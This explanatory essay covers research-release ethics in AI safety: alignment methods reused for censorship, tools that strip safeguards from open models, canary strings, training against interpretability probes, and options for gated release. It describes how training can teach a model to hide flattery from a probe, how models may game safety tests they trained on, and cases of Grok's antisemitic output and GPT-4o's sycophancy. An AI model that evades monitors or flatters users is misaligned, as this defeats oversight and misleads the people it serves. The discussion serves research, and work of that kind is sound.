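Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML conference paper, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A method that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can equally teach it to refuse questions about the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square.

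Any alignment method suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety training. They accept that societies disagree about hard cases such as hate speech. But they count a use as misuse, even on the strictest definition, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
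- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decisions.

The first condition relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which nearly all states formally accept, so it depends less on the politics of whoever applies it than a general ban on "propaganda" would. The second is harder to apply because most AI companies adjust their models in private and for profit, and people will disagree about when this comes at users' expense. Neither condition depends on what the inventor of the method wanted, so a use could be misuse under this definition even if the inventor was happy with it.

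Ball and Hackemann then go through three stages at which someone can control a model.

| Method | What someone needs to misuse it | How deep the change goes | Reported example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Control of the original training, great expertise and very large computing resources | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material | Chinese companies screening data with lists of forbidden keywords |
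| Preference training | Access to the weights and moderate to high computing resources | Persistent, though further training can undo it | Sets of political questions that Chinese models must refuse |
| Run-time controls, such as hidden instructions and output filters | Access to the running system and often very little computing | Superficial | The Chinese model Yi-large replacing an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

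Their most specific evidence comes from a 2024 Wall Street Journal report. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions for testing whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures don't show how well the resulting models comply, or which training methods the companies use.

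Ball and Hackemann also discuss private owners. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to produce antisemitic answers and praise Hitler.

In one of their examples, Western models also avoid some political subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because censorship had already shaped the Chinese text they learned from. This doesn't involve an alignment method, and the companies that trained the models needn't have intended it.

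#### Whether published research made the difference

Ball and Hackemann show that censors use the same kinds of methods as safety teams, but don't test whether the censors needed published alignment research. To test this, somebody would have to trace a censorship system to particular publications and work out what its builders would have done without them.

The research probably made little difference to run-time controls. Hidden instructions are ordinary text that any company running a chatbot can write, and governments were controlling search engines and social media long before language models became a concern. Compiling 70,000 test questions takes a lot of staff but no new science. More accurate classifiers are a partial exception, because methods that improve filters for dangerous requests can also improve filters for dissent.

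The argument is stronger for preference training, which often relies on a reward model. A company that has learned the technique from published papers can make its model refuse political questions without a separate filter. But companies also learned from those papers how to make a model follow instructions at all. A Chinese developer would have wanted the technique even if censors had asked for nothing, and could then apply it to political questions at little extra cost. Publication therefore probably made censorship cheaper, mostly because it made every useful chatbot cheaper to build.

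Newer methods train a model from a written set of principles, so an owner can change its values by editing a document. Ball and Hackemann think this makes ideological control easier, which is plausible. Their closest example is a chatbot that the Chinese regulator planned in 2024, based partly on Xi's political philosophy, but they don't say how its developers trained it.

Companies in China censor their models because the law requires it. Under rules from 2023, AI-generated content must reflect "socialist core values". The government can also use the cruder method of keeping models out, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, when they consider objections to their paper, that China has done this with Western models.

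Their paper is a public objection from within the field, since both write as alignment researchers. They object to a class of uses, though, and quote no statement from the inventors of preference training about Chinese censorship. They do not want alignment research to stop, because models with weak safeguards have already harmed people. They call for tests that reveal what a model suppresses, for competition between models, and for researchers to discuss misuse more honestly in their papers.

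### Removing safety training from open models

Some people use published research to remove restrictions from models. The maker of one tool for doing this said it had produced more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads, according to a Financial Times report of May 2026 (published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*).

Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids removing safeguards, so at least one owner of a widely used model has objected in advance. The newspaper doesn't report the views of the researchers whose findings such tools draw on. They could be appalled, or they could think that publishing the weakness was the best way to get it fixed. The download figure comes from the tool maker and doesn't measure how many people used the models for anything harmful.

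Not everyone would call this misuse. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that ways of getting round a model's refusals are a kind of "freedom insurance", like private networks for people whose government censors the internet. A model that no longer refuses political questions could help a reader in such a country. But the altered models in the newspaper's tests also answered questions about poisons and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

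### Canary strings

A canary string is an unusual sequence of characters that an author puts in a document to ask AI developers not to train on it. Developers can search for the string and discard every file that contains it. Alignment researchers have good reason to want their work excluded, because a model trained on a published safety test may recognise the test and pass it while behaving differently elsewhere, and a model trained on descriptions of its monitors may be harder to monitor.

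Developers can learn what the author wants from the string instead of guessing. Like A's README, it is a request and works only if developers look for it and choose to comply.

AI developers haven't always kept marked material out of their training data. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests whose files are marked with a canary string, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. It left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

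Outsiders can't reliably work out how often this happens, because the leading developers seldom publish their training data. Testing whether a model can recite a canary string doesn't reliably show whether it trained on the document, because it may have seen the string only on a web page that quoted it, or may have learned from the document without memorising the string. Canary strings also fail when somebody copies a text without the string, as people easily do when they quote or summarise a paper. Anyone who publishes a safety test with a canary string should therefore assume that some developers will train on it anyway.

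### Training on interpretability tools

Real researchers disagree about the general method B plans to use. Suppose a developer trains a model to minimise L + λp, where L is its ordinary training error, p is the score from a flattery probe and λ sets how much the score counts. Training can lower p by making the model flatter people less or, as A warned, by making its flattery harder for the probe to detect.

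Training against a simple probe could hide information about flattery from it, because the probe's output, w·h + b, depends only on the part of the activations h along the direction w. Training can reduce that part while the information moves into other directions, where the rest of the model can still use it. The probe then detects less flattery, although the model's answers haven't changed.

#### Why some researchers oppose it

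In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can check a model fairly at the end. If developers train a model on an interpretability tool's output, the tool stops being an independent check. He therefore recommends being "very hesitant" to do this with production models. He also warns developers not to consult the tool too often during one training run, because each adjustment they make in response leaks a little information about the test.

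Anthropic's researchers developed some of the field's main tools, so Amodei's advice is the nearest real equivalent to the request in A's README. But it is narrower than A's request, because he was writing about models that a company intends to release and didn't tell researchers to avoid experiments. He also can't speak for everyone who has published a probe.

The argument intensified in early 2026, when Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced that it wanted to use these tools to guide training. The company had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The opening post of the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* called Goodfire's plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". Critics use that name because training on an interpretability tool's output eventually makes the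 tool less reliable.

#### Why others pursue it

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* starts from the problem that, in ordinary training, a model learns everything in an example, including things nobody wanted to teach it. A model trained on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also starts using the slang. Goodfire uses interpretability tools to break this change into labelled parts, and wants to let developers keep the arithmetic and reject the slang.

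Goodfire accepts that the obvious ways of doing this fail. For example, if a developer only blocks the direction that represents pirate slang, the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire also agrees that a model can learn to fool a probe when training uses the probe naively, but says fairly simple changes prevent this in its own experiments.

Its main example is a project to reduce hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire used a probe's score as a reward, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can't improve its score by rearranging its activations, because the probe never reads them. It can only raise the score by writing different text, though that text might still include false statements the probe misses. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training,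 and that the probe still worked on the newly trained model. Goodfire has a product to develop, so these results need independent confirmation.

To answer Amodei, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute would suit training, because developers have to run them constantly. Slower, more thorough tools could check the finished model. Goodfire admits that this is only a hypothesis, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models store information. A model that learned to evade one of them might evade several. Goodfire also says any solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

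One critic in the forum discussion asked whether choosing among the labelled parts of a change really differed from penalising bad thoughts. Another replied that it would differ only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, and that because they can't, the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand.

#### Where the two sides differ

The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by an interpretability researcher, defends this research without endorsing its use on leading models. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and the author sees no reason in principle to exclude measures taken inside the model. Some goals may be easier to specify with internal measures, such as getting a model to do the right thing for reasons other than knowing that somebody is watching. The author doubts that interpretability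 works well enough yet to serve as the final test, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models.

The author thinks training against one fixed probe may do limited damage, because researchers can fit a new probe afterwards. Refitting the probe every hundred steps and training against each new version seems more dangerous, since it could teach the model to store information where no probe can find it. The author also worries less about using the method to improve coding style than about using it to make a model honest, because training for honesty might make the tools people need for detecting deception less effective.

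Some of the disagreement in the replies is over questions that nobody yet has the evidence to settle. The author thinks that a probe is harder to fool when it supplies only a reward, because training then gets no direct information about how to change the activations. A critic expects instead that a model trained on rewards will learn a more general kind of evasion that defeats other probes too. Companies have used reward models for years, which complicates both views. The author notes that such a model is close to a probe on a language model's last layer, and that nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result.

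They also disagree about what companies would do with the research. The author thinks leading developers are unlikely to adopt the method soon, because it would be awkward to add to their training systems. One respondent estimates that adding it would take a few days. Another critic fears that companies will use any method that appears to solve a problem unless someone has already proved that it hides the problem, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. That fear is a reason to publish experiments that look for hidden failures alongside any that report success.

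B's experiment could supply some of the missing evidence. B would train one model with direct information from the probe and another with the probe's score only as a reward. B would then collect readers' ratings as before and examine both models with a newly fitted probe and a different kind of tool. The results would support Goodfire's optimism if readers found much less flattery and the new tools could still detect what was left. If readers found as much flattery as before while every tool detected less, A's warning would apply to far more than A's own library.

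## Choosing how much of an interpretability or alignment result to release

Group A published its library with the paper. It could have avoided part of its dispute with Group B by publishing the paper alone, requiring people to apply for the code, or keeping both private. Each option would have kept the library from some people A worried about, but also from many more it wanted to help. A had to choose before anyone downloaded the code, because it can't recall copies.

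### What each option holds back

| Option | What outsiders get | What stays back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | Paper, code, data and any trained probe or model | Nothing |
| Paper without code | An account of the method and results | Working tools, and the labour of building them |
| Staged release | A smaller or weaker version first, and the rest later | The strongest version, for a time |
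| Gated release | The paper, plus the code or data for approved applicants | The code or data, from everyone else |
| Sharing with named groups | Whatever the authors send to recipients they have chosen | The sensitive part, from anyone they didn't choose |
| No publication | Nothing | The method, the results and often the fact that the work exists |

Many releases combine several of these options. *REPRO* (2026) presents a program that automatically searches for prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards. The program is public, but the attacks it found go only to companies that request them and whose models appear in the evaluation. This only partly restricts access to such attacks, because anyone can run the program to find their own.

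*FORGE* (2026), which studies how planted documents can mislead AI research assistants, explains its method in enough detail for other researchers to check it and compare defences. It withholds the scripts that build the attack and the finished documents, so an attacker who read the paper would still have to do the engineering. *RLSpoofer* (2026), which is about forging the hidden marks that identify AI-written text, keeps its attack code private during peer review, so reviewers have to judge the attack from a description. The form of any release will be decided after acceptance.

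Full release can also be reasonable for security work. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) promises to release all its code and data after acceptance, including prompts that might help attackers. It argues that the prompts consist of well-known keywords and that the experiments covered old flaws, which developers had presumably already fixed. That argument wouldn't apply to a tool that finds new flaws.

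### GPT-2, released in stages

The best-known staged release in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version, but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November. Before the full release, it gave selected research partners access to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

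In August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, two graduate students at Brown University released their own reproduction of the largest model. OpenAI released the original about eleven weeks later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

People still draw opposite lessons from the lack of misuse. It could mean that the fears were exaggerated or that the delay gave others time to prepare, and nobody can rerun 2019 with an immediate release to find out. The episode does show that a withheld model can stay out of reach for months when reproducing it takes a lot of computing, but only until somebody else decides to reproduce and release it.

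Staged release suits a model that comes in several sizes. Although a probe doesn't come in different sizes, A could have first released one for a small, old model and waited to see how people used it before releasing one for a model that companies sell.

### The disagreement among interpretability researchers

An attack tool is worrying because a particular person might run it, whereas a finding like induction heads might speed up progress across the whole field. Restricting access to the code does little to prevent the faster progress, because the paper itself contains the sensitive information.

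#### Deciding case by case

In 2023 some interpretability researchers proposed weighing how much each result would help people align models against how much it would help them build more capable ones. Under their proposal, results that offer little to capability researchers should be released widely, while those that offer them a lot should at first be shared only with a small number of trusted people and organisations.

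They preferred a test to a general rule because a few publications probably account for most of the effect. A researcher who has published five minor papers without harm has learned very little about the effects of publishing a major one.

A result's benefits for safety and for capabilities may rise together. A tool that explains a network well enough for someone to repair its faults probably also explains it well enough for someone to improve its performance. The test is therefore clear for minor results, which hardly need it, and uncertain for a breakthrough. Researchers may also learn only years later which use a result helped more.

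#### Publishing nearly everything

Other researchers think the worry is mostly misplaced. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on making models more capable, so a paper that reaches both groups should speed up interpretability by a larger proportion. They also point out that tools improve through use. Thousands of people report bugs in a popular programming library and add small features to it, and a private library gets none of this help. On this view, only someone who expects a single insight to solve interpretability would think secrecy has few drawbacks.

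Some people also argue that choosing a project matters more than deciding whether to publish it. If publishing a result would be harmful, they say, the researcher would usually have done better to work on something else. This is good advice for someone planning research, but it doesn't help someone who already has the result.

#### Sharing privately

A third group thinks that too much is already public. They argue that models are easier to improve than to understand, and that many more people are paid to improve them, so capability researchers will get more out of a celebrated interpretability paper than safety researchers will. They would like a community whose members share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to make models more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small alignment organisation in California, went further in 2018, announcing that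 it would keep most of its new research private by default.

Supporters of private sharing have struggled to explain how it would work between organisations. They have suggested websites with approved readers, confidentiality agreements, and legal promises not to use a result for capabilities without the authors' permission. An independent researcher without contacts would have trouble getting access.

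Another problem with trusted circles is that many of the best-resourced interpretability teams belong to companies that also build the most capable models. If A shared a finding only with those teams, it would go to the people best placed to use it for capabilities, while university researchers who might have found a mistake in it would never see it. A promise about how the finding would be used wouldn't make much difference unless it bound the whole company.

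#### Wanting the improvements

Potts wants interpretability researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models, and to "diversify away from AI safety". He sees improving models as a large part of the purpose of interpretability research, while cautious researchers count it as a side effect. This difference bears on how much to release, though Potts doesn't discuss withholding results.

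His reason is partly that interpretability has done little for safety so far. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour, without any warning from analysis of its internals, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. The example is uncomfortable for A, whose probe is meant to detect sycophancy.

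If current interpretability methods contribute little to safety, the case for publishing them is weaker, because withholding them does little harm to safety. The case for withholding them may be weaker too, since they may also contribute little to capabilities. Potts disagrees on capabilities, and credits interpretability with several improvements to models. He also expects the safety benefit to come later, when behavioural tests start to fail.

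#### Near-total transparency with recorded exceptions

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that outsiders need to be able to check claims that a model won't do something dangerous, because such claims are hard to prove and mistakes about them can have serious consequences. Navaie therefore asks alignment researchers to register their plans in advance and to release code, data, trained models and tests before publication.

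Exceptions are possible, on a ladder with four levels:

- **L0:** everything is public, as far as the law allows.
- **L1:** the material is public except for sensitive prompts, weights or attack details.
- **L2:** vetted outsiders get the sensitive material under agreed terms.
- **L3:** the researchers announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen.

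Authors can't choose the release level alone. The decision belongs to a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. The committee has to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when the decision will be reviewed. The members sign a public log entry. Anyone may challenge the restriction, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new members.

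Every level, even L3, requires at least an announcement. Someone who favours private sharing might object that announcing a new architecture already alerts competitors that there is something to find. That objection is much weaker for an attack tool or a probe.

The procedure would also address the complaint that gated releases give authors the veto they lack under an open licence. An author who controls access can turn away a critic as easily as a fraudster. Turning away critics quietly is harder when a committee that includes outsiders makes the decision, gives its reason in writing and allows appeals.

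Navaie has stronger evidence for the problem than for the proposed rules. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, and only one met the standard for transparency. Navaie coded all ten alone, and the statistical upper limit on the share of papers with independent checks was 27.8%, which suggests such checks are uncommon. No journal or laboratory has tried the full set of rules. Following them would be expensive for a small group, though Navaie asks much less of exploratory work than of claims that a company uses to justify deploying a model.

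*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) makes a related complaint that more important claims about the safety of the most advanced models often come with less disclosure, whereas researchers in most of machine learning expect more. The proposal would not require anyone to publish dangerous material, so it is compatible with gated access for the people who check the claims.

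### What researchers did in 2026

Recent release statements are easiest to find in security research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 argument that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the structure of the field, and their warning against applying the rules for software flaws wholesale to AI. Researchers can borrow procedures from these statements but shouldn't assume that the balance of risks is the same.

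#### Code for approved researchers

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the safeguards of commercial language models. The team will not publish the code that automates the attack, because that would make it much easier to repeat on a large scale. Qualified researchers with a legitimate research purpose can apply for the code and the experimental material. Before publishing, the team told the affected companies what it had found and offered to help them reproduce it.

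They published the results because developers who didn't know about the weakness couldn't test for it. This is a good argument for publishing the paper, and it doesn't require publishing the code. However, their release statement doesn't specify who will judge the applications or what a rejected applicant can do.

*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) requires anyone requesting its code and data to give an institutional email address, a professional affiliation and a short explanation of how they will use them. These questions are easy to ask and would stop an anonymous harasser, but they would also stop a competent researcher with no institution and let through a dishonest one with a university account.

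B would have passed such a check easily, but A would have learned of B's plan before B had the code and could have sent the results of its unpublished trial at once. That early notice may be more useful to an author than the power to refuse.

#### Papers that don't mention release

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, since revised to include work from 2026), Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for testing purposes. Researchers had released code for 39% of the papers and printed the attack prompts without the code in another 11%. They withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons in only 7%. The remaining 43% contained no statement about whether the system was available.

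In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that attackers could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported, so some groups may have taken steps they didn't mention.

In 2026, all six security conferences that Happe and Cito compared reserve the right to reject a paper that fails their ethics requirements. USENIX Security's rules, the most demanding of the six, don't specify how much to release, but they require authors to weigh benefits against harms, explain their decision to go ahead, and list either their mitigations or the risks they have left unmitigated.

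#### Thirteen test collections

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether a model refuses to write malicious code. All thirteen were open to anyone from their first release. Five stated no licence on their preprint page or dataset card, but there may be one in the repository. None had a documented takedown policy, although a person who found something dangerous or private in a collection might have been able to open an issue on GitHub.

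Young and Moody recommend that future collections should:

- state a licence at first release, preferably on the preprint page as well
- document a takedown policy, with a named maintainer and an address for removal requests
- consider gated access if the prompts ask for working malware
- number their versions and keep a stable format
- give a maintainer contact separate from the paper's general correspondence address

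Most of this takes little effort. Two lines on the preprint page would cover the licence, the maintainer's address and the time allowed for a takedown. Gating takes more effort, and Young and Moody leave open how dangerous a collection should be before its authors restrict it. They recommend their own group's collection as the model for gating, and disclose that it is theirs.

That collection, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), shows how little restricting access can achieve. Researchers have to apply for the 1,554 prompts, but every prompt comes from one of four earlier collections that were already public. An attacker who was turned away could go to the originals, and would mainly lose the convenience of having the prompts sorted and labelled in one place.

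Its takedown promise is more useful. Two of the four sources had no explicit licence, so the group relied on fair use to include their prompts and promised to remove prompt text within thirty days if any of the original authors asked. The group thus chose to let authors get their text removed on request, when they might otherwise have had to go to court.

### A simple model of withholding

A rough calculation can help an author decide whether to withhold code that other people could eventually rewrite. Suppose the author publishes the paper and puts the code behind an application form. Compared with full release, the gain is

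D × (h − (1 − g) × b) − c

where D is the number of weeks until somebody reimplements the code and releases it, h is the harm avoided in each of those weeks, and b is the benefit that research would get each week from open code. The share of that benefit which survives under gated access is g, and c is the cost of running the access scheme. Harm, benefit and cost have to be in the same units, which is already a large demand.

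In an invented example, withholding for six weeks (D = 6) avoids 3 units of harm a week (h = 3), full release would bring 10 units of research benefit a week (b = 10), and the scheme has a cost of 2 units (c = 2). If approved researchers keep 80% of the benefit (g = 0.8), research loses 2 units a week. The net gain from withholding is then 1 unit a week, or 6 over the six weeks, which leaves 4 after subtracting c.

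If there is an application form but nobody gets access through it, g is 0. Research then loses all 10 units a week, 7 more than the harm avoided, and the result is 6 × (−7) − 2 = −44. An author who offered no access would save the 2 units for the scheme and end up at −42. With these numbers, the author needs to preserve a little over 73% of the research benefit to break even. A scheme that takes two months to answer emails won't preserve that much, because the code will be public after six weeks.

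The result also depends on how quickly someone can rewrite the code:

| Weeks until reimplementation (D) | Gain if g = 0.8 | Gain if g = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | −44 |
| 2 | 0 | −16 |
| 1 | −1 | −9 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 |

As D approaches zero, both columns approach −c. Withholding then neither prevents harm nor delays research, so the author bears the burden of an access scheme for no benefit. AI-assisted rewriting lowers D for many projects, particularly small libraries with a detailed paper. It lowers D less for large trained models, which take a long time to reproduce mainly because of the computing.

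But a longer delay doesn't always favour withholding, because it multiplies whatever happens each week. With g = 0, a delay of 27 weeks, about as long as it took to reproduce the largest version of GPT-2, would give −191.

People who disagree about publication would put different numbers into the formula. Someone who favours private sharing expects faster progress in capabilities to make h high, while Potts would probably count much of that progress under b. The calculation can't settle this dispute, but an author can use it to check whether the dispute affects the decision, which it doesn't when D is close to zero.

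The model leaves out a good deal:

- It treats harm as a steady weekly amount. A small chance of one catastrophe would need a different calculation, and an author might reasonably refuse to average it with the convenience of other researchers.
- It assumes that the gate holds. If an approved applicant leaks the code after two weeks, D becomes 2 and the gain of 4 disappears.
- Defenders may use open code to prevent harm, in which case h is smaller than it looks and could be negative.
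- An author can open a gate later but can't take back a full release. When h is very uncertain, this is a reason to begin with some restriction and set an early date for reviewing it.
- The people who benefit and the people who are harmed may be different. A sum can come out positive while strangers who never heard of the research bear all the harm.

It also assumes that the paper will be published. When the danger lies in the idea itself, the author has to compare publishing the paper with not publishing it, and D becomes the time until somebody else makes the same discovery, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

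### A release checklist for Group A

An engineer could rebuild A's probe from the paper in days or weeks. With the harm and benefit figures above, a delay of one or two weeks gives a gain between −1 and 0 even under a well-run access scheme, so A has little reason to gate the library. Leaving the method out of the paper would extend the delay, but it would also prevent readers from checking A's results.

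A does have a good reason to keep one thing private, a second probe trained on different labelled answers. A can use it to examine models that other people have trained against the public probe. This follows Amodei's comparison with a test set. A model might learn to evade both probes, so A should also have people read the answers. A should tell readers that the private probe exists and let an outside researcher run it on request to check A's results.

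Before releasing the library, A should complete five items.

1. **Licence.** A asks its university to confirm who owns the code and to approve the terms. It puts the full licence text in the repository, names the licence in the paper, and licenses the labelled answers separately. If A wants its request about training signals to bind anyone, the university must make it a condition in the licence now, with the drawbacks that use limits bring.

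2. **Intended use, with reasons.** The README explains that the probe is for measuring flattery, and asks people not to train a released model against it. It then gives the results of A's trial as evidence. A should add that it welcomes experiments which test this warning, as long as the trained models stay private. B would then have known from the start that its internal experiment was acceptable and its public adviser was not.

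3. **Contact.** A names a maintainer and gives a group address that will still work after the doctoral student who wrote the code has left. It asks people planning an unusual use to write before they start, and undertakes to reply within two weeks. Reports of misuse or private data go to the same address under a separate subject line, so that they don't wait behind questions about installation.

4. **Access plan.** A lists what is public (the paper, the code and one trained probe) and what isn't (the private probe, and any labelled answers that contain real users' messages). For each restricted item it gives the reason, who may apply, what they must send and who decides. At least one of the people deciding should come from outside A. The plan also sets a date, perhaps six months after release, when A will either lift each restriction or explain why it still needs it. Messages that users never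 agreed to share stay private whatever the date.

5. **Response to misuse.** A decides in advance what it will do if, for example, a start-up advertises a low probe score as proof of honesty. It will write to the company, publish a dated notice with the evidence in the README, and tell the hosting site if the company has broken the site's rules. It will stop offering downloads only if new copies would add to the harm, and will then leave a notice and tell researchers how to get the archived version. If someone finds their own messages in the data, A will remove them within a stated time and ask known copyholders and archives to do the same.
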